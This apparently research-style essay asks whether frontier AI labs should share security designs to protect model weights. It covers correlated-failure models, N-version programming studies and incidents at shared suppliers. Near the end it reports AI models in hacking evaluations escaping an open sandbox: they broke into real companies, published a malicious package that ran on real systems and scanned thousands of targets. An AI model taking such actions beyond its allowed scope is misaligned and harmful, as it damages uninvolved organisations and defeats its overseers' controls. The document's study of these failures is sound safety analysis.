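The break-even depends mainly on the number of labs. When the risks are small, a first theft is nearly five times as likely among five independent labs as among five that fail together. Making the labs fail together prevents about four first thefts for every total failure it adds, so the break-even is close to 4. It is 3.9 if each lab's risk is 1 percent, and falls to 1.8 if the risk is 30 percent, because several independent thefts then often happen in the same period. With only two labs, the break-even is exactly 1 at any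 level of risk. A common design therefore offers more on this measure when there are many labs to protect.

The half-common arrangement is never the best of the three at a fixed level of risk. Going from independent to half common lowers the chance of at least one theft by about 13 percentage points, and going from half to fully common lowers it by another 17.5. Each step adds about 5 points to the chance of total failure, so whenever the first step is worth taking, the second is worth even more. This weakens the case for proposals that labs share some of their defences, unless sharing also makes those defences better.

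Nobody has measured *B*. If one stolen copy is enough for a thief, *B* may be well below 3, which favours the common design. If the labs' models differ a good deal, or a surviving lab is needed for defence, *B* could be much higher. It could also be higher for a simultaneous shutdown than for simultaneous thefts. Without a view about *B*, a reader cannot use this model to choose between two arrangements of equal quality.

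### A better or worse common design

People who favour a common design usually expect it to be better than what the labs would build themselves. The next table therefore compares five independent labs, each at 10 percent risk, with a fully common design at several risk levels. Independent designs have the lower expected loss when *B* is above the figure in the last column.

| Risk under the common design | At least one lab fails | All five fail | Break-even *B* |
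|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 19.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.02 |

A common design can be twice as weak as the designs it replaces and still reduce the chance of at least one theft, from 41 percent to 20, because the thefts now all happen together. Every lab is still easier to rob, and the average number of thefts doubles from 0.5 to 1. If all that matters is whether anything gets out, the common design is worse only when its risk exceeds 41 percent.

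The calculation can also start from *B* and work out how secure the common design has to be. If the loss of every lab would add 10 units, the common design must bring the risk below 3.7 percent to be worth having. If it would add 100, the risk must be below about 0.4 percent, which means the common design must be about 25 times as secure as the labs' own. That is a demanding standard against top state operations. Much of the disagreement about a common design may therefore come from different assumptions about *B* rather than different views about engineering.

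### Labs of unequal quality

Real labs are not equally secure, and the weakest has a large effect on the chance of a first theft. Suppose the five labs have independent risks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. The chance that all of them escape theft is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 40.2 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 59.8 percent. Without the weakest lab, it would be 33 percent. The chance that all five fail is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.0008 percent.

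| Arrangement | At least one lab fails | All five fail | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab keeps its own design | 59.8% | 0.0008% | 0.77 |
| All adopt the best design and fail together | 2% | 2% | 0.1 |
| All adopt the middling design and fail together | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| All reach the best lab's quality but fail independently | 9.6% | Almost nil | 0.1 |

If every lab adopts the best design, keeping the labs' own designs has the lower expected loss only when *B* is above about 29. If every lab adopts the middling design, that threshold falls to about 5. Even the middling design makes a first theft one-sixth as likely as it is under the present mixture, because it improves security at the two weakest labs and makes the labs' failures coincide.

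The last row separates these two effects, and it qualifies the case for uniformity. About 50 points of the drop in the chance of a first theft, from 59.8 to 2 percent, come from every lab being as good as the best, and fewer than 8 come from the labs failing together. If the weak labs could learn the strong lab's methods without copying its flaws, they would get most of the protection against a first theft and keep nearly all the protection against total failure. The balance is different for the middling design. Bringing every lab's risk to 10 percent, with independent failures, lowers the chance of a first theft only from 59.8 to 41 percent. Making the failures coincide lowers it another 31 points, to 10 percent.

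Sharing the middling design cuts the risk of theft from 40 to 10 percent at one lab but raises it from 2 to 10 percent at the strongest. If the strongest lab also has the most capable model, the group could suffer fewer thefts and still lose something more valuable. The calculation leaves this out because it gives all labs equal weight. It also assumes that a lab adopting another's design will have the same risk, which is optimistic when some of the difference comes from the staff who run it.

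Felten's point that adopters ignore the risk they create for others applies here. A lab that cuts its own risk from 40 to 2 percent has made an excellent decision for itself, and so have three others that follow it, but together they have raised the chance of total failure from 0.0008 to 2 percent, a 2,500-fold increase. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, found the same tension among banks after the financial crisis. A bank reduces its own risk by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread theirs in similar ways, several are more likely to fail together.

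In the model systems that Beale and colleagues studied, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how exposed the banks are to risk and how diverse they are. They suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways from one another. A regulator of AI labs might do something similar, but the argument assumes, as theirs does, that the harm grows disproportionately when several institutions fail at once, and that assumption is disputed for stolen weights.

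### Where the model is least reliable

All the percentages above are illustrative. No public record of thefts exists that could be used to calculate the risk at a frontier lab, let alone the part of it that labs share. Nuclear engineers have records of failed pumps and still find β hard to estimate. Suppose the records from pairs of pumps show eighteen cases in which one pump failed and one case in which both did. If the operators always tested both pumps together, the standard formula in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide gives a β of 10 percent. If they tested one pump at a time, and the other only after a failure, the estimate is about 5 percent. The analyst usually doesn't know which method each plant used. In computer security, Bohme and Kataria found only anecdotal evidence for correlation. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (2006), they tried to improve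 on it with data from honeynets, networks of decoy computers that record attacks.

Probabilities can describe a defender's uncertainty about theft even if the attacker leaves nothing to chance, because the defender does not know which flaws the system contains or which of them an attacker will find. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) make this argument in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. They compare the objection that probabilities do not apply to deliberate acts with one that people once made about software failures, which are "systematic" because the same input always triggers the same mistake. They think both objections misunderstand where the uncertainty lies.

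The assumption that a common cause defeats every lab is probably too pessimistic. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide, the beta-factor model can be reasonably accurate for up to three or four backup components but generally exaggerates the danger beyond that, because common causes do not always defeat every component. The guide also describes a model in which some shocks defeat each component only with a certain probability. If the 5 percent chance of a cause that defeats all five labs is replaced with a 10 percent chance of one that defeats each lab half the time, each lab's total risk is still 10 percent. The chance of at least one theft rises from 27.5 to 31 percent, while the chance of theft from all five falls from 5 to 0.4 percent. The estimates for total failure are therefore much less certain than those for at least one theft.

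The same calculation shows why different designs may protect less than the independent case suggests. A capable state that decides to target AI labs raises the risk to all of them at once, even if their designs have nothing in common. The attacker is then a common cause of failure that using different software cannot remove. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a campaign and it succeeds against each lab half the time, the chance of total failure is again 0.4 percent, about 400 times the figure for independent labs.

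Attackers also choose their targets, so the risk at each lab is not fixed. If a common design attracted enough extra effort to raise its risk from 10 to 20 percent, the break-even *B* would fall from 3.1 to 1.0. Attackers' choices can also make a theft less likely. In the example with unequal labs, the figure of 59.8 percent applies if somebody makes a serious attempt on every lab. An attacker who could make only one attempt would presumably try the weakest lab, and would succeed 40 percent of the time.

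Sharing a design makes only some kinds of attack correlated across labs. Bohme and Kataria distinguish correlation within a firm from correlation between firms. Worms such as Blaster and Sasser were correlated between firms, infecting Windows machines all over the world. Insider attacks are highly correlated within a firm but only weakly correlated between firms, since an employee may be able to reach many of his employer's systems but few of anyone else's. The risk from a bribed engineer therefore belongs mostly in *q*, whatever software the labs use. If insiders cause much of the total risk, a common design will lead to fewer simultaneous thefts than the fully common rows of the tables show. Correlation within a lab still matters for layered defences, because an insider may be able to pass several layers at once.

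The model also leaves out cascades of the kind Geer described. An example would be a thief using his access at one lab to enter another. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide keeps cascades separate from common-cause failures.

Timing can reduce *c* even when labs use the same design. In one of the guide's examples, a plant services three similar pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. If the crew makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably reveal it before they repeat it on the third. Labs with a common design could install each update at one lab before the others. This should work well against a faulty update that visibly stops systems from working, but a hidden flaw that a thief exploits quietly might pass every test and reach all the labs.

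A longer period changes the comparison as well. Suppose that each lab's risk is 10 percent a year, and that each year's risk is unrelated to the last. After five years, the chance of at least one theft is 93 percent with independent designs and 41 percent with a fully common design. The chance that every lab has been robbed is about 1 percent with independent designs and still 41 percent with the common one. The break-even *B* falls from 3.1 to 1.3, because several independent thefts over five years are likely but count as only one unit of harm. In practice, the risks in different years are probably related. If the common design has a serious flaw from the beginning, attackers get another chance to find it every year, while a quiet first year is some evidence that the design has no such flaw and that later years will be quiet too.

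## Whether separately built systems fail separately

Nobody has measured how often an attack that defeats one AI lab's security design would also defeat another's. The closest evidence comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which separate teams write the same program and engineers run all the versions side by side and accept the majority answer. The method works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same inputs.

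### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Airlines and railways were already relying on the idea that separately built systems fail separately in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their results differed by too much. This comparison catches a mistake that only one program makes, but if both make the same mistake, their results match and the system keeps running.

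Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

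Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, they would have coincided on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code.

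An attacker who has broken into one lab would want to know whether the same attack will work at the next. The published counts give the equivalent figure for the students' programs. When one program failed on an input, another program picked at random had about a 1.8 percent chance of failing on it too, which is about 36 times the roughly 0.05 percent expected if failures were independent. The second program still gave the right answer about 98 percent of the time.

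Some pairs were much more alike than that average suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input. Drawing programs from two universities did not help much, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

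About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and many of these shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults.

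The experiment covered one problem, its programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The experiment had originally led them to conclude only that several versions may still be better than one, but by less than independence would predict. The problem was not confined to students, since Knight and Leveson cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe.

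### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The students did not need to copy from each other to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on input *x*. A program picked at random then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so over all inputs

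P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A variance is never negative, so on average separately written programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

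The same reasoning applies to labs if *x* is an attack and θ(*x*) is the proportion of possible security teams whose design would let it through. Suppose that 80 percent of attacks would each defeat 5 percent of designs, and the other 20 percent would each defeat 30 percent. A design picked at random then fails against 10 percent of attacks. The chance that an attack defeats two such designs is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30², or 2 percent, which is twice what it would be if failures were independent. If an attacker tries the same attack on five labs, the chance that all five fail is about 0.05 percent, nearly fifty times the figure under independence. The chance that at least one fails is 35 percent, compared with 41 percent under independence.

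In this example the labs share no components and their engineers have never met. The hard attacks take the place of the common cause in the earlier model, although no single flaw is responsible. Eckhardt and Lee count programs as failing together even when different mistakes cause the failures. Because the mistakes can differ, a thief gains less from breaking into one lab than he would if both had the same flaw. Two labs might both have weak code for reading complicated files, because such code is hard to write. A thief who has succeeded at one lab then knows where to look at the other, but he may still have to find a second flaw and write a second exploit.

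### Deliberately different methods

The result changes if the teams work in different ways, so that what is hard for one is easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the chance that both programs fail is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

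The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. In the example above, suppose the second lab's method also lets through 30 percent of hard attacks and 5 percent of the rest, but a different 20 percent of attacks are hard for it. An attack then gets past both labs with probability 0.75 percent, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* likewise finds that forced diversity can in theory do better than independence.

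A lab that relied mainly on specialised hardware and another that relied mainly on restricting its staff's access might complement each other, because a flaw in a chip would hurt the first more and a bribed employee would hurt the second more. But there is no practical way to guarantee that two designs have different weaknesses.

It is hard to check whether separately built systems fail independently, even once they exist. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses and their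 failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million uses, and confirming that would take several hundred million trials.

### Flaws that operating systems share

In security, researchers can count the published flaws that affect more than one product. Garcia and colleagues did this for 11 operating systems, using 2,270 vulnerabilities from 18 years. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) reports that the study found large potential gains from running copies of a service on different systems. The best set of four was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003, whichever type of vulnerability mattered most to the user. Another study, of more than 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007, found significant benefits from simply combining different off-the-shelf products.

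These results are more encouraging than those from the students' programs. One likely reason is that the operating systems have different histories and purposes, and nobody wrote them all to one detailed specification. Their development was closer to the deliberately different methods that Littlewood and Miller had in mind.

Labs would probably not do as well, because the researchers picked the best of the 330 possible sets of four systems from 11 after seeing the data. Labs that choose their designs separately would get something closer to an average set. The figures also cover only published flaws, whereas a capable state may be relying on flaws that nobody else knows about.

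Hernandez-Castro and Rossman also propose a measure of diversity taken from ecology. If *p*ᵢ is the share of computers that use system *i*, the effective number of systems is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ). Five equally common systems score 5, and a single system scores 1. Desktop computers in June 2013 scored 1.39 if Windows, Mac and Linux each count as one system, and 3.97 if every version of each is treated as unrelated. The most powerful supercomputers scored only 1.27.

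The measure is useful for comparing markets but of little use for labs, because the user must first decide which designs count as different. Five labs would score 5 if their designs counted as unrelated and 1 if they counted as the same. Which score is more accurate depends on the flaws the designs share, and the formula does not include those.

### When another version makes things worse

Adding a software version that shares no flaws with the existing ones can still weaken security if it has more flaws than they do. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack on an office network of 2,003 computers in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. Most of the computers ran four applications on an operating system and its libraries, and most pieces of software had a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw. The attacker broke into some computers from outside,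 tried to take over their operating systems and used those computers to reach others. The researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

The proportion of compromised applications rose from 36.9 to 45.1 percent when about half the computers ran a second operating system that was twice as likely as the first to have a flaw. It fell from 40.8 to 38.9 percent when about half used a better browser. With ten versions of every program, all as good as the original, average damage hardly changed, but it rose gradually rather than in sudden jumps as the attacker acquired more exploits. Ten mediocre versions could be worse than one good one. If each had a 20 percent chance of a flaw and the attacker could exploit all of them, the damage was 1.5 times as high as in a uniform network whose software had a 10 percent chance of a flaw.

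Chen and colleagues also report that diversity at every level of the software reduced the damage by 39 percent. But in that test, the diversified programs were half as likely to contain a flaw, and the attacker could exploit every flaw. Their own comparison of equally good versions suggests that nearly all of the reduction came from better software rather than variety.

They then dropped the assumption of independence. If ten versions of a program each have an unrelated flaw, an attacker needs ten exploits to compromise them all, but if there are only five distinct flaws among them, five exploits are enough. Anyone who assumes independence will therefore overestimate the attacker's work. Whether the flaws are related makes almost no difference to the damage done by an attacker who already has all the exploits.

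When the attacker had two exploits for each program, adding versions brought no significant benefit until there were more than ten, because with fewer he could usually exploit every flawed version. Five labs are well below that number.

The simulation used an assumed network and assumed flaw rates, gave the attacker no help from insiders, and did not allow firewalls to be compromised. It measured the average proportion of the network that the attacker compromised, and correlation between failures need not change that average. The results are therefore better evidence about the importance of quality than about the danger of losing every lab.

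A companion simulation, *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021), let the defender switch versions during an attack. Regular switching improved security only if it was frequent and covered much of the network, which is expensive. Switching in response to a detected attack was much more effective in most cases. A lab could do this only if it had another design ready and noticed the intruder in time.

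### Code written by AI models

Labs now have AI models write and review much of their code. If the models make the same mistakes, labs that have never shared code could end up with the same flaws.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 language models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Buying from two leading companies may therefore give less variety than buying from two companies whose models are less accurate.

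Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A model that reviews another's code might approve a security flaw for the same reason. This is a guess, since the study used quiz questions and job applications, not code. It also measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is not the same as how often both are wrong.

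In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked each to write one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

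Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages hardly helped. Within each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 inputs, so almost all of these inputs must have been the same in all three.

Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of their students' shared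 faults came from ambiguity. On either account, labs that separately implement the same written standard could all get the same clause wrong.

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that majority voting still reduced failures. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. Labs get no such benefit against a first theft, because one lab's successful defence does not undo a theft from another.

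The voting results imply that about 18 of the 48 programs shared the 419 failures. If one AI program fails on an input, another therefore has a roughly 15 percent chance of failing on it too, compared with 1.8 percent for the students' programs. A single AI program failed about half as often as a student's, but two AI programs picked at random failed together about four times as often as two student programs.

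This is one experiment, and a single mistake accounts for nearly all of the overlap in failures. A different specification might have produced much less overlap, or more. The specification is also decades old, so the models may have seen it or solutions to it in training. Quality again mattered at least as much as variety. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex tool failed even once, so a user who knew in advance which tool was best would have done better using it alone than relying on an average group of three.

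### How much independence the labs could expect

If labs' designs behaved like the programs in the two programming experiments, roughly 2 to 15 percent of each lab's risk would be common to the others. Putting those shares into the earlier model, with five labs that each have a 10 percent risk, gives the following results.

| Share of each lab's risk that is common | At least one lab fails | All five fail |
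|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| 15% | 37% | 1.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

On these figures, total failure would be roughly 7 to 50 times less likely with separately engineered systems than with a common design of the same quality, but still hundreds of times more likely than if the systems failed independently. The chance of at least one theft would be nearly as high as with full independence, so the labs would have most of the disadvantage of different designs and only part of the benefit.

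The range is only a guide, because a program's failure on a random input is very different from a theft. A thief looks for the hard cases on purpose and can use what he learns at one lab to decide what to try at the next. The programmers in these experiments shared little more than a specification, while labs buy many of the same components, recruit from the same small group of specialists and use similar AI models to write code. But a security design includes buildings, staff and procedures, which may vary more than programs for a single task. The common share for real labs is probably above 2 percent and could well be above 15.

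Labs that want more independence than this would have to plan their differences. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. To do the same for labs, somebody would have to compare their weak points, which each lab has good reason to keep secret from the others.

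## Suppliers, software and hardware that AI labs share

Labs keep their weak points secret from one another, but many of their suppliers are publicly known. Cloud providers and chipmakers announce their AI customers, and after an incident at a shared supplier, several labs may have to explain it within a few weeks. These announcements and incidents show part of what the labs' security designs have in common and what an intruder at a supplier would get.

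### Who supplies whom

The table lists some of the suppliers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as of late 2026. The entries for clouds and chips come mostly from company announcements from 2025 and early 2026. Labs do not publish complete lists of their suppliers, so each entry may be incomplete.

| Lab | Clouds and data centres | Accelerator chips | Open-source software | Data contractors | Outside evaluators |
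|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google | Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras, Amazon's Trainium | PyTorch, Kubernetes | Mercor | Irregular, METR, UK AISI |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia | XLA | Mercor | Irregular, METR, UK AISI |
| Google | Its own | Its own TPU | JAX, XLA | Mercor | Irregular, UK AISI |
| Meta | Its own, plus Nebius and CoreWeave | Nvidia, AMD, its own MTIA | PyTorch | Mercor (work paused in April 2026) | Irregular |

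Accelerator chips do the arithmetic for training and running models. PyTorch and JAX are libraries for building models, Kubernetes distributes work among machines, and XLA translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

The column on data contractors is the least certain. OpenAI mentions data from third parties and human trainers in its GPT-5.6 documentation but doesn't name the companies. Mercor's name comes from journalists. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers, and *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) adds Google.

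The labs differ most in their chips. OpenAI and Meta depend heavily on Nvidia, while Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so a flaw in Nvidia's products wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the leading chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Anthropic's and Google's models also both use XLA, software for the TPU. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some of Claude's faulty answers to a hidden bug in XLA.

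Google competes with Anthropic and OpenAI and also rents them computers. To run a model on a rented machine, a lab has to put the weights on that machine, at least in encrypted form. A serious break-in at Google's cloud could therefore threaten the models of more than one lab, even if every lab had designed its own defences well.

Using several kinds of chip mainly helps a lab keep running, while using different chips from other labs mainly helps prevent them all from losing their weights together. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so if one kind fails, Anthropic can still serve customers with the other two. But there are copies of the weights on all three, and a thief needs a flaw in only one. Google relies on its own chips, which makes an attack on another lab less likely to work on Google too.

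### A flaw in Nvidia's software

Cloud providers often use containers to share one machine among several customers. A container packages a program with everything it needs and separates it from the other programs on the machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit lets a program inside a container use the machine's Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) that could let an attacker run code with more authority than a container should have. The possible results include data tampering and information disclosure, according to Nvidia's description, which is reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

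The cloud security company Wiz found the flaw, which scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025). TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37 percent of cloud environments. Nvidia released a corrected version.

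The customers most at risk were those who shared a machine with strangers. An attacker could rent a container on the same machine and try to reach other customers' data from there, which might include a model's weights. The 37 percent figure overstates this danger because it includes environments with the flawed software where strangers could not rent space. If a lab fills whole machines with its own work, an attacker would first have to get a program into one of the lab's own containers.

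Nobody has reported that an attacker reached model weights this way. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw the day after its publication and found no exploitation but "total" technical impact, according to the GCVE entry. That assessment was too early to rule out later attacks on companies that were slow to update. The flaw did not affect models on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, because those chips do not use Nvidia's toolkit. It is the table's best example of how hardware differences would have limited the number of labs a single flaw could expose.

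### The LiteLLM compromise and the breach at Mercor

LiteLLM is a free library that lets an application use AI models from many companies through one interface. The Next Web reports that it is downloaded 97 million times a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of the library that collected passwords and access keys from the computers they were installed on. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the public registry of Python software, blocked them. An alert from NHS Digital, which handles technology for England's health service, puts the block almost three hours after the upload. The Next Web dates the attack three days later than LiteLLM does.

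LiteLLM believes that attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran as part of its release process. Many other companies also used Trivy, and The Next Web reports that the earlier attack on it compromised more than 1,000 business software environments.

Many companies that used LiteLLM were not exposed. According to LiteLLM, the malicious versions could affect people who installed or updated the library during the attack without specifying a version. Users of its cloud service were not affected, and neither were customers who ran its official packaged server, because that package specifies the exact version of each component. Two labs could therefore both have used LiteLLM and only one of them lost its passwords. This supports Schneier's objection that machines with the same software still differ in their settings. A company that never updates would also have avoided the attack,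 but it would miss the next real security fix.

Mercor did not escape. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI labs, and it confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" that the LiteLLM attack affected. Several labs then had to work out what they might have lost:

- **Meta** paused its work with Mercor and investigated, as a company spokesman confirmed in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.
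- **OpenAI** continued its projects. It told reporters that the breach did not affect its users' data, but it was still checking whether its proprietary datasets were exposed, according to Benzinga.
- **Anthropic** declined to comment.

Most of the more dramatic details come from criminals or people suing Mercor. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of the company's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, describes 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interviews and identity documents. Nolan notes that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, since researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security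 incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor's spokeswoman did not immediately answer questions about the claims. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) records at least seven class actions, but the complaints are also allegations rather than findings.

Even the hackers' inventory does not include any lab's model weights. Mercor had no obvious need for them, because a company can write exam questions and grade answers without a copy of the model. The security firm Halborn claims that information from the leak helped unauthorised people use Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back because it could find zero-days. That would be serious if true, but people who use a model on Anthropic's computers do not have its weights, and Anthropic can cut off their access.

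The greater danger was to research secrets. A contractor that works for several labs may know how each one selects data, how it wants examples labelled and what it is trying to teach its next model, so one break-in could expose several labs' methods. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the breach exposed any lab's training methods.

The breach does not seem to have hurt Mercor much with investors. By July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Labs that want safer contractors probably can't rely on the market to punish careless ones.

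### One evaluator and four labs

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests the hacking ability of new models before the labs release them. In its tests, a model has to break into an imaginary company's computers to find a piece of hidden information. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during these tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

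Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three cases involved Irregular's environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

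The other labs described similar events. OpenAI blamed a wrong setting in the test environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's model also got out during a test with Irregular. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional target.

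People disagree about whether to count these as one failure or several. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) accepts this and argues that the affair is mainly about how labs manage suppliers. But a critic named Woodward told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident.

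Woodward's argument is more convincing. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents, and only the first matches the coincidence of names that Irregular writes about. The most likely explanation is that one badly chosen company name affected models from several labs, and that the open internet connection also allowed accidents in other scenarios. In the nuclear engineers' terms, the open connection was a root cause and the shared evaluator was the coupling mechanism. Anyone estimating how often labs fail independently should not count the four labs' disclosures as four separate pieces of evidence.

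No one reached model weights in these incidents, as far as the companies have disclosed. The intrusions started in the tests and reached companies that had no part in them. Anthropic runs such evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and Irregular has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems.

Evaluators can do much of their work without the weights. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which sends requests to OpenAI's computers and returns the answers. But OpenAI also gave METR access to a version without the usual safeguards, which evaluators often need to measure what a model can do. Someone who broke into an evaluator's systems could perhaps use such a version until the lab noticed, so evaluators are attractive targets even if they never hold the weights.

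Using different evaluators might have limited the damage but would not have removed the problem. UK AISI had an incident of its own with OpenAI's models. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. Irregular and Anthropic did not notice the intrusions that began in April until Anthropic's review in July. Better monitoring helps, but realistic hacking tests are hard for anyone to contain, and Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separate teams will tend to fail together on hard tasks.

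The shared supplier also helped spread the warning. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Irregular's mistake. Anthropic found its own three cases the next day and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each lab had used a different evaluator with a different mistake, Anthropic's discovery would have been much less useful to the others.

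### A stolen key at Microsoft

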